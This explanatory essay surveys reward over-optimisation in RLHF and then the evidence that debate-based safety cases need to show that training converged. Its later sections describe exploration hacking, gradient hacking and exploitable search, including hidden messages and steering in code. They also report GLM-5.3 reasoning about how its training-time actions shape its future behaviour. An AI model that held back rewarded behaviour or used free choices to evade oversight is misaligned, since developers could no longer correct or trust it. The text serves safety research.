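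A judge's accuracy was a poor guide to the policy it would produce. The judge in that run agreed with the gold judge on 83.2 percent of test pairs, while the same model untrained as a judge agreed on 60.0 percent. Yet at step 460 the policy trained with the untrained judge had a gold rating of 542, compared with 501 for the policy trained with the more accurate one. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate at every size, but judges that answered directly produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. The accuracy test used stories by people, whereas during policy training the judges compared stories by a policy that kept changing. A policy can also learn slowly from an accurate reward model when the model's scores lie close together.

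How far one can usefully optimise depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the qualities of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a share $p$ of all answers suits a given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, no policy can gain more than

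$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and contain no information about the rest, so a policy can at most pick the best of those $2M$ answers that suits the prompt. If $p=1$, increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the useful divergence only from about 7 to 13. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, but $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies, so the result still needs to be tested with reinforcement learning.

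### Answers that people rarely compared

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, reproduce over-optimisation with only three possible answers. The first has a true reward of 1 and the others have 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons between the first and second answers, but only one between the first and third. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third answer wins that comparison with probability $1/(1+e)$, or 0.27. If it wins, it has no losses in the data, so its maximum-likelihood score is infinitely higher than the first answer's. The fully optimised policy then always gives the third answer and earns 0 instead of 1. A KL penalty does not help, because the infinite difference in score outweighs any finite penalty.

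Such a mistake becomes almost certain as the number of rarely compared answers grows. If ten worthless answers are each compared with the best one once, at least one of them wins with probability 0.96. More data may not help if some answers are still rarely compared. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any number of comparisons there is a three-answer problem in which the fully optimised policy picks a worthless answer with probability at least 0.09.

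One remedy is pessimism, which subtracts a margin from each score, with a larger margin for answers that have fewer comparisons. Zhu and colleagues propose another. After each pass through the data, they move the recorded outcome of every comparison towards the reward model's own prediction. The reward model learns slowly from a rare comparison, so the recorded outcome drifts towards an even split before it can distort the scores much. In a test with a 6-billion-parameter gold model, the gold score of policies trained against ordinary reward models began to fall within a few thousand steps, while it kept rising for policies trained with the smoothed data.

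### Optimality among supported answers

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, propose to exclude answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. They call a token supported in a given state if it has a positive probability there in the reward model's training data. They then aim for the policy with the highest expected score among those that produce only supported tokens. If the data for the two-letter model contain no answers that start with b, that policy always produces aa, whatever score bb gets.

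Behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO) gives every unsupported token the lowest possible value and leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged once the policy writes only supported tokens. Repeated improvement with these values provably raises the expected reward at every step until the policy is the best of those that write only supported tokens.

The proof assumes that every policy in the iteration reaches every state with positive probability. This can't hold for text, because the improved policies in the proof are deterministic and write only one answer to each prompt. A weaker result still holds, because choosing the best of the supported tokens in every state is policy iteration with a smaller vocabulary. This finds the best policy that uses only those tokens, although some rounds may not raise the reward at the prompt. But the team's implementation uses PPO, which learns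 only from the states it visits, so it isn't guaranteed to find that policy.

The definition of support also has to be loosened, because taken literally it would allow only answers that are already in the data. Dai and colleagues therefore train a network to predict the next token in the data, and count a token as supported if its predicted probability exceeds 0.0001. A 200-token answer can pass this test at every token even if its overall probability is only about $10^{-800}$, so a supported answer need not resemble a typical one.

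The distinction was still informative. One proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9 percent of pairs with supported answers and 58.1 percent of pairs with unsupported ones. Two repeated runs gave 71.6 against 62.3 percent, and 74.8 against 59.0. With proxies of three sizes, BSPO reached a higher gold score than five other methods, most of which over-optimised. In a further test, GPT-4o took the place of the gold model and compared the tuned models with the initial one:

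| Method | Win rate at step 79 | Win rate at step 158 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| PPO with the lowest score from several reward models | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The restriction does not correct errors on supported answers, where the proxy was still wrong about a quarter of the time. Dai and colleagues also note that a new kind of prompt may have no supported answers.

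### What a certificate would have to cover

Let $r^\star$ be the true reward and $J^\star$ its expected value. For a policy $\pi$ and any rival $\pi'$,

$$J^\star(\pi')-J^\star(\pi)\;\le\;\big[J(\pi')-J(\pi)\big]+\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r-r^\star]\big|+\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r-r^\star]\big|.$$

The certificates discussed so far bound only the term in square brackets. Suppose a developer proves that this term is at most 0.01, but the reward model could be wrong by 0.5 on average for each of the two policies. The true shortfall could then be as large as 1.01.

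Comparing the policy only with supported rivals makes the second term easier to control. It also makes the one-token test smaller, since the test can skip the states that follow an unsupported token. But the certificate no longer covers unsupported answers that really are better.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the reward model's average error on a given policy's answers. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this error is at most $C\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the distribution of its training answers. The factor $C$ is the root mean square, over that distribution, of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the distribution. For best-of-n sampling from the same distribution, $C$ is about $n/\sqrt{2n-1}$. If $\sqrt{L}$ is 0.1, the bound is 0.15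 for $n=4$, 0.29 for $n=16$ and 1 for $n=200$. A bound of 1 is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1 anyway. $L$ is also hard to measure, because people report which answer they prefer, not the answers' true scores.

### From training prompts to new ones

A policy that is optimal on the training prompts may do badly on others. In principle, a large enough network could memorise a perfect answer to every training prompt and write nonsense for all other prompts. Several results from 2026 limit the gap in performance between training prompts and others.

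Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove that a stationary point on $n$ training prompts falls short of the best policy on new prompts by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, ignoring logarithms. They assume that the true reward is available and linear in fixed features, that the policy is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of a linear score in those features, and that the training prompts cover nearly all the feature directions that new prompts use. The gradient on any set of prompts is then

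$$V(\theta)\,(\theta^\star-\theta),$$

where $V(\theta)$ is the average covariance matrix of the features, and $\theta^\star$ contains the weights of the true reward. The same weights are therefore optimal for every prompt, so learning one prompt never conflicts with learning another. All stationary points on the training prompts are equally good too, so here a small gradient really is evidence of a small gap. A language model that learns its own features has neither property in general, and the team tested the theory only in small simulations. To match the $1/\sqrt n$ rate, the proofs also call for about $n^2$ steps of exact gradient ascent or $n^4$ steps of the stochastic version. For 10,000 prompts, that is $10^8$ or $10^{16}$ steps.

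Tang and colleagues allow a learned reward model and clip the log-ratio in the KL penalty to between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. For a policy chosen without looking at the $n$ prompts, with $K$ sampled answers to each, the measured objective differs from its true average by at most

$$\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\Big)\,(1+2\beta\tau)\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 10,000 prompts, eight answers each, $\beta=0.1$, $\tau=10$ and 95 percent confidence, this is 0.06. Unlimited answers per prompt would reduce it only to 0.044, so beyond that point a developer needs more prompts. The clipping and the reward model's errors add further terms to the total. Tang and colleagues use a different technique for policies that training has fitted to the prompts, but a developer can apply the simple bound directly by setting some prompts aside.

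*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) instead compresses the tuned model, because a model with a short description has little room to memorise prompts. In its simplest form, for rewards between 0 and 1 and $m$ training prompts, an argument of this kind bounds the drop on new prompts by

$$\sqrt{\frac{b\log 2+\log(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $b$ is the number of bits needed to describe the tuned model, given the base model. With 10,000 prompts and 95 percent confidence, guaranteeing a drop of at most 0.1 leaves only about 280 bits for everything that tuning changed. The argument also needs a reward with a known range, which an ordinary reward model lacks.

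These results all concern new prompts from the same source as the training prompts, so they don't cover cases where users start asking different kinds of questions.

### Stopping early or repairing the objective

One response to over-optimisation is to stop training before the optimum. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score peaked while the proxy score was still rising, so stopping at that peak would have given the best policy. Stopping early can also help when training the reward model. Zhu and colleagues show that after one gradient step from equal scores, each answer's score depends only on its wins minus its losses. In their example, the first answer has about 460 more wins than losses and the third has at most one more, so the reward model ranks them correctly even if the third answer's only comparison came out wrong.

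It is hard to know when to stop optimising without an independent measure of quality. A divergence limit that works for one method may not work for another, because PPO moves much further from the initial policy than best-of-n sampling does for a similar gain. The proxy score isn't a reliable guide either. Dai and colleagues tested a method that holds the proxy score near the level where over-optimisation had begun in earlier runs, and the gold score kept changing even though the proxy score stayed near that level.

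Early stopping also protects mainly against rare errors in the reward model. The policy may never produce an overrated answer like bb during training, but common habits that the reward model overrates, such as apologising or the flattery in the earlier example, spread early. Anyone who later samples 16 answers from the policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest resumes the optimisation that the developer stopped.

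The alternative is to repair the objective so that its optimum is a policy people want, for example by collecting fresh comparisons during training and updating the reward model. If $u$ and $v$ stay constant and each of $k$ rounds covers an equal share of the distance $d$, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that these updates add $v\,d\log k$ to the final gold score. They do not recover the gain lost to independent noise.

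Aouad and colleagues' proof scores each answer by its average true quality given all the comparisons, which would be an ideal repair. In their model, every policy's expected score then equals its expected quality, so optimising the score cannot make answers worse on average. Under this score, Zhu and colleagues' third answer would get only a modest score for its single win. But calculating the average requires correct assumptions, made before seeing any comparisons, about how quality varies, and nobody has such assumptions for real text. No repair based on the same judgements helps when those judgements are wrong. Gao and colleagues mention labellers who choose answers that only appear to do what the labellers want, but their experiment leaves out this source of error.

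Repairing the objective is the better aim, because a proof of optimality is useful only if the optimal policy is a good one. A KL penalty or a restriction to supported answers builds the stopping point into the objective, so the optimal policy stays close to answers the reward model can score reliably instead of pursuing the highest possible score. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty gave no better gold score than stopping an unpenalised run at the same divergence, so its only advantage here is that it defines an optimum one can test for. Someone still has to choose the penalty's strength, and the best basis for that choice is fresh human comparisons of the tuned policy's own answers. Until those comparisons show that the repaired objective produces a good policy, it makes sense to stop training when the policy starts to do worse in them, even if the reward model's score is still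 rising.

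## Why do some safety arguments need evidence that training has converged?

Some arguments for an AI system's safety work only if training has nearly reached the optimum, even though stopping earlier can protect against a flawed reward. These arguments start from a proof that every optimal policy has some desirable property, such as giving honest answers. The proof may not apply to a policy that falls short of the optimum.

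### Guarantees that hold at the optimum

The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "asymptotic guarantee" to mean a proof that a system will meet some specification if its training has enough resources, such as time, network capacity and good human data. In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau places this approach between testing a model on datasets, which can't cover every case in advance, and proving that a particular model never writes code with a hidden backdoor, which seems too hard. An asymptotic guarantee combines a proof about the optimum of a training objective with experimental evidence that training reached that optimum.

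A short calculation shows how much depends on that evidence. Suppose every false answer scores at least $m$ below the best answer to the same question. Each false answer then adds at least $m$ to the optimality gap, so

$$\text{share of false answers}\;\le\;\frac{J^*-J(\pi)}{m}.$$

A policy with no gap gives no false answers. But with $m=0.5$, a gap of 0.05 allows up to 10 percent of answers to be false, and guaranteeing a share below 1 percent requires a gap below 0.005. Without a bound on the gap, there is no limit on the share of false answers. For example, if bb is the honest answer in the two-letter model, every optimal policy is honest, but a training run that gets stuck at aa produces a policy that never gives the honest answer.

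### The debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for a system that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. People may be unable to judge such a system's work unaided, so the sketch uses debate training, in which two models argue about an answer, a judge picks the winner, and reinforcement learning rewards the models accordingly. The judge is a model that simulates human judgement.

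One debater, a prover called Alice, breaks her case for an answer into subclaims, and the other, an estimator called Bob, gives each subclaim a probability. This design is meant to make it a losing strategy to use obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can locate with a feasible amount of computation.

The safety case rests on four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
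2. At any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training while the system is in use keeps the error rate low.
4. The system cannot do unacceptable damage with so few errors.

To support the last claim, the sketch limits the system to sessions of perhaps 12 hours in an offline datacentre, which is reset after the system sends back something like a research paper. With an error rate of 1 percent, a job of 1,000 actions contains about ten errors. Standard learning theory treats errors as random, but UK AISI warns that a sufficiently advanced model might choose where its errors fall. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error does the worst possible damage, and the argument works only if sabotage would take more errors than the system can make. If training had stalled at an error rate of 10 percent, the same job would contain about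 a hundred errors.

The sketch refers to an equilibrium instead of an optimum because two policies train at once. At a global equilibrium, neither debater could raise its expected reward by switching policies while its opponent's policy stayed the same. Each debater has an ordinary optimality gap when the other's policy is held fixed, so a developer has two gaps to bound. The equilibrium is approximate if both gaps are small, and local if neither debater can gain from a small change to its own policy.

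### The evidence for an equilibrium

Buhl and colleagues divide the claim about equilibrium into three subclaims:

| Subclaim | Proposed evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Some efficient pair of models plays an approximate global equilibrium | A proof for the chosen debate protocol | Classic results assume unlimited computation |
| Training has reached a local equilibrium | Diminishing returns from training, and outputs that look roughly reasonable | A plateau has many possible causes |
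| This local equilibrium is approximately global | A tractability result for tabular games, and guarantees about exploration | The debate game is not tabular, and no robust exploration guarantee exists |

The first subclaim excludes cases like the factoring example, where a best policy exists but no known model could carry it out. Debaters with unlimited computation can settle a very large class of questions by playing optimally, but that doesn't help real models. Buhl and colleagues instead ask for a proof that Bob needs at most a polynomial factor more computation than Alice.

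The evidence for the second subclaim is much weaker than it may appear, because returns also diminish when updates are too small, when noise obscures the gradient, or when a model has stopped exploring. Competition makes the reward curve even harder to interpret. If Alice's gain is always Bob's loss, their rewards can stay level whether both are improving at the same pace or both are stuck. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* lists as an open problem whether learning theory can detect that a model is at a local minimum of its loss, which corresponds to a local optimum here.

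For the third subclaim to hold, training must first be able to find the global equilibrium in a realistic time. Buhl and colleagues cite a result that a computer can find equilibria of tabular Stackelberg games in time proportional to the size of the game. In these games, one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. They call this weak evidence because their own game is not tabular. The result also doesn't show that gradient descent would find the equilibrium in that time, and Li and colleagues' chain of states shows that gradient descent can be slow even in the tabular case.

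Buhl and colleagues also say that the training time may have large constants or exponents. A model may have learned something only as an intuition from many examples, and turning that intuition into a deductive argument could take a huge tree of subclaims. If each claim requires ten subclaims and the tree is eight levels deep, the bottom level has 100 million claims.

Next, the sketch has to show that training won't settle at a worse equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues guess that the main danger is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain rewarded behaviour so that training won't reinforce it. They call this mostly a hunch and leave the space for evidence blank. They say the argument could also fail because of gradient hacking, in which a model uses knowledge of its own loss to manipulate how gradient descent changes it, or because training reaches an ordinary local optimum. They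 set gradient hacking aside by assuming that the system is only slightly superhuman, but they have no good evidence against an ordinary local optimum.

The hunch probably underestimates ordinary failures. The two-letter model does not act strategically, yet it stalls at half the achievable reward, and in one of Khatri and colleagues' comparisons, low numerical precision alone lowered the ceiling. Even a perfect defence against exploration hacking would not prevent these failures.

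### When a model avoids a rewarded behaviour

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines exploration hacking as strategically altering exploration during reinforcement learning to influence the result of training. In a debate, Bob might be able to find a counterargument that exposes a false claim but never use it. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* points out that this could lead to a wrong conclusion even when every policy that maximises the reward is safe.

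Suppose a particular objection would raise Bob's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.9 on the questions where it applies, but Bob makes it in only one in a million debates on those questions. Training will hardly ever sample the objection, so the gradient is almost zero and his win rate on these questions stays at 0.3, which is 0.6 below what he could achieve by making it.

These numbers would be the same if Bob did not know the objection existed. Jang and colleagues' definition also requires that the model has the hidden ability, which it might show by producing the behaviour in response to a similar prompt or after a small change to its weights. The distinction matters because a model that holds back on purpose may keep doing so when developers change the training recipe, and it may be hiding the behaviour they need to see. Jang and colleagues' experiments suggest that sufficiently capable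 language models could resist reinforcement learning in this way.

A model can do this only if it considers how training will change it. GLM-5.3 sometimes did so in standard tests that mentioned neither training nor future models, according to *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman's 2026 report for the safety organisation Apollo Research. It reasoned that a misaligned action could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. It seemed to treat the goals it was protecting as the ones its developers intended, but the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit developed from elaborate reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning.

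The blogger thezvi, in *Misaligned!*, quotes Apollo's estimate that this reasoning appeared in about one or two of every thousand runs. A model that held back in two runs out of a thousand could hardly hide a behaviour from training, because it would still show the behaviour in the other 998. Exploration hacking has to be far more consistent. But the estimate comes from tests of a finished model, and the rate could have been different during training. Højmark and Newman call for studies over the whole course of training, which is also when evidence of convergence has to be gathered.

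thezvi argues that models shouldn't resist the intent of training even to protect good goals, because developers need to be able to correct bad ones. The argument also applies to convergence. A model that withholds rewarded behaviour for good reasons still leaves a gap, and the reward curve doesn't reveal its reasons.

### Proposed exploration guarantees

Buhl and colleagues use the term exploration guarantee for evidence that a model isn't missing substantial reward from strategies it hasn't explored. Nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee, but Buhl and colleagues are optimistic because the problem is fairly well defined. A developer can ask how much reward a model is missing without first defining scheming.

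One approach is to train a second model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. If it predicts little gain anywhere, the first model may already have found its best strategies. This could estimate the remaining gap in reward with little compute, but it wouldn't bound the gap. It also assumes that the predictor can generalise from tried strategies to untried ones. Good average accuracy wouldn't show that it can. If Bob's objection applies to 1 percent of questions, a predictor that misses the whole gain of 0.6 on those questions and is right on all others has an average error of only 0.006.

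**Best-of-n from a trusted model.** Developers could sample many arguments from a model that they trust not to hold back, and keep the best. If these arguments earn more reward than the tuned debater's own against the same opponent, the tuned debater is missing reward. The difference is a lower bound on its gap for the raw reward, provided that the chosen arguments also win in fresh debates, since some may have been chosen because of a lucky verdict.

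Buhl and colleagues hope to use such results to estimate how much a model should discover with more training. The method can miss a lot, because a model that developers trust may be weaker. If only the stronger model can find Bob's objection, sampling from the weaker one won't reveal it.

Another test is to freeze Alice's policy and train Bob further against her. If her reward didn't fall much, Buhl and colleagues would take that as evidence that she wasn't exploration hacking. A large fall would prove that the original pair was not at an equilibrium, because Bob had a better policy available.

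A small fall says less about Alice than about Bob. Suppose Alice earns 0.4 with her present arguments and could earn 0.7 with better ones, whatever Bob does. More training for Bob leaves her reward at 0.4, so she passes the test with a gap of 0.3. To find that gap, one would have to freeze Bob and train a new Alice as well. If $v(A,B)$ is Alice's expected reward and her gain is always Bob's loss, their two gaps add up to

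$$\max_{A'}v(A',B)-\min_{B'}v(A,B').$$

This total is zero exactly when $A$ and $B$ form a global equilibrium. Newly trained debaters may not reach the true maximum and minimum, so the measured total can be too low but not too high. The method can therefore show that $A$ and $B$ are not at a global equilibrium, but it can't prove that they are.

It also assumes that the new debater explores properly. In the sketch, both debaters come from the system under test, and a copy that starts from the same weights might avoid the same arguments. A debater trained from a trusted model would not have that problem, but it might again be too weak.

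Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that new methods for examining a network's internals will be needed. One proposal is to use explanations of the network's computations to estimate whether training stopped because of poor exploration or because it reached an equilibrium. Another draws on singular learning theory, which studies networks in which many different weight settings give the same behaviour. Researchers would use structure in the weights to look for extra training data that would have an unusually large effect on reward. Finding such data could be a sign of exploration hacking.

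Pfau suggests looking for a principled set of directions in which to change the weights, then checking that performance stays stable under those changes. In theory, this could bound how much reward is available within some distance of the current weights. The directions would have to capture every important change, and random ones are a poor substitute in a network with billions of weights. Pfau says researchers are still far from such results.

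The task may still be easier than proving local optimality in general. If a model already has the hidden ability, a small change to its weights or prompt may bring it out, so researchers needn't rule out every better policy. But this would not show whether training had missed strategies the model never learned.

Buhl and colleagues also propose studying models that researchers have deliberately made to hold back. If certain training methods reliably got these models to stop holding back, developers could argue that the same methods would work on their own model. This argument assumes that a model that learned to hold back by itself would respond the same way.

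When training uses a KL penalty, the formula for the best policy suggests a further check. With the opponent held fixed, the optimal policy under that penalty gives the highest-scoring answer at least as much probability as the reference policy does. If the reference policy made Bob's winning objection once in a hundred debates and the tuned policy makes it once in a million, the tuned policy is not optimal. Samples from the reference policy could reveal the objection that the tuned policy now rarely makes, but only if the reference policy wasn't already avoiding it.

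### Many policies can be optimal

Even if a developer could solve all these problems and prove that a policy had no gap, the reward might allow several best answers, and the policy could choose among them for reasons the reward doesn't cover. Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving named this the exploitable search problem. UK AISI gives the example of a misaligned model that writes correct code but picks versions that make later attacks easier or that carry hidden messages. Pfau describes a research assistant that gives only reasonable answers but consistently steers people away from one line of research.

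If each of 1,000 programming tasks has eight equally good solutions, a model can make 3,000 bits' worth of choices without losing any reward. The debate judge might catch an error in any single answer, but these solutions contain none. Training for longer wouldn't help either, because the policy is already optimal.

A KL penalty removes this freedom at the exact optimum, because equally good answers must keep the same relative probabilities as under the reference policy. But a model near the optimum can still have much of it. If the reference policy gives the eight solutions equal probability, always choosing a particular one lowers the objective by $\beta\log 8$, which is about 0.02 at $\beta=0.01$. A model certified to have an average gap of at most 0.005 could therefore still choose freely on about a quarter of the tasks. Where it has to vary its answers, it could vary harmless details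 such as variable names and keep control of the details that matter.

Pfau considers a related remedy, rewarding a model for spreading its probability over as many good answers as possible. He expects that training could not reach the optimum because there are so many possible texts. He and his colleagues are instead looking for a game between models in which, at the optimum, the choice among high-reward answers looks random to a limited set of tests. A safety argument based on that game would also need evidence that training had converged.
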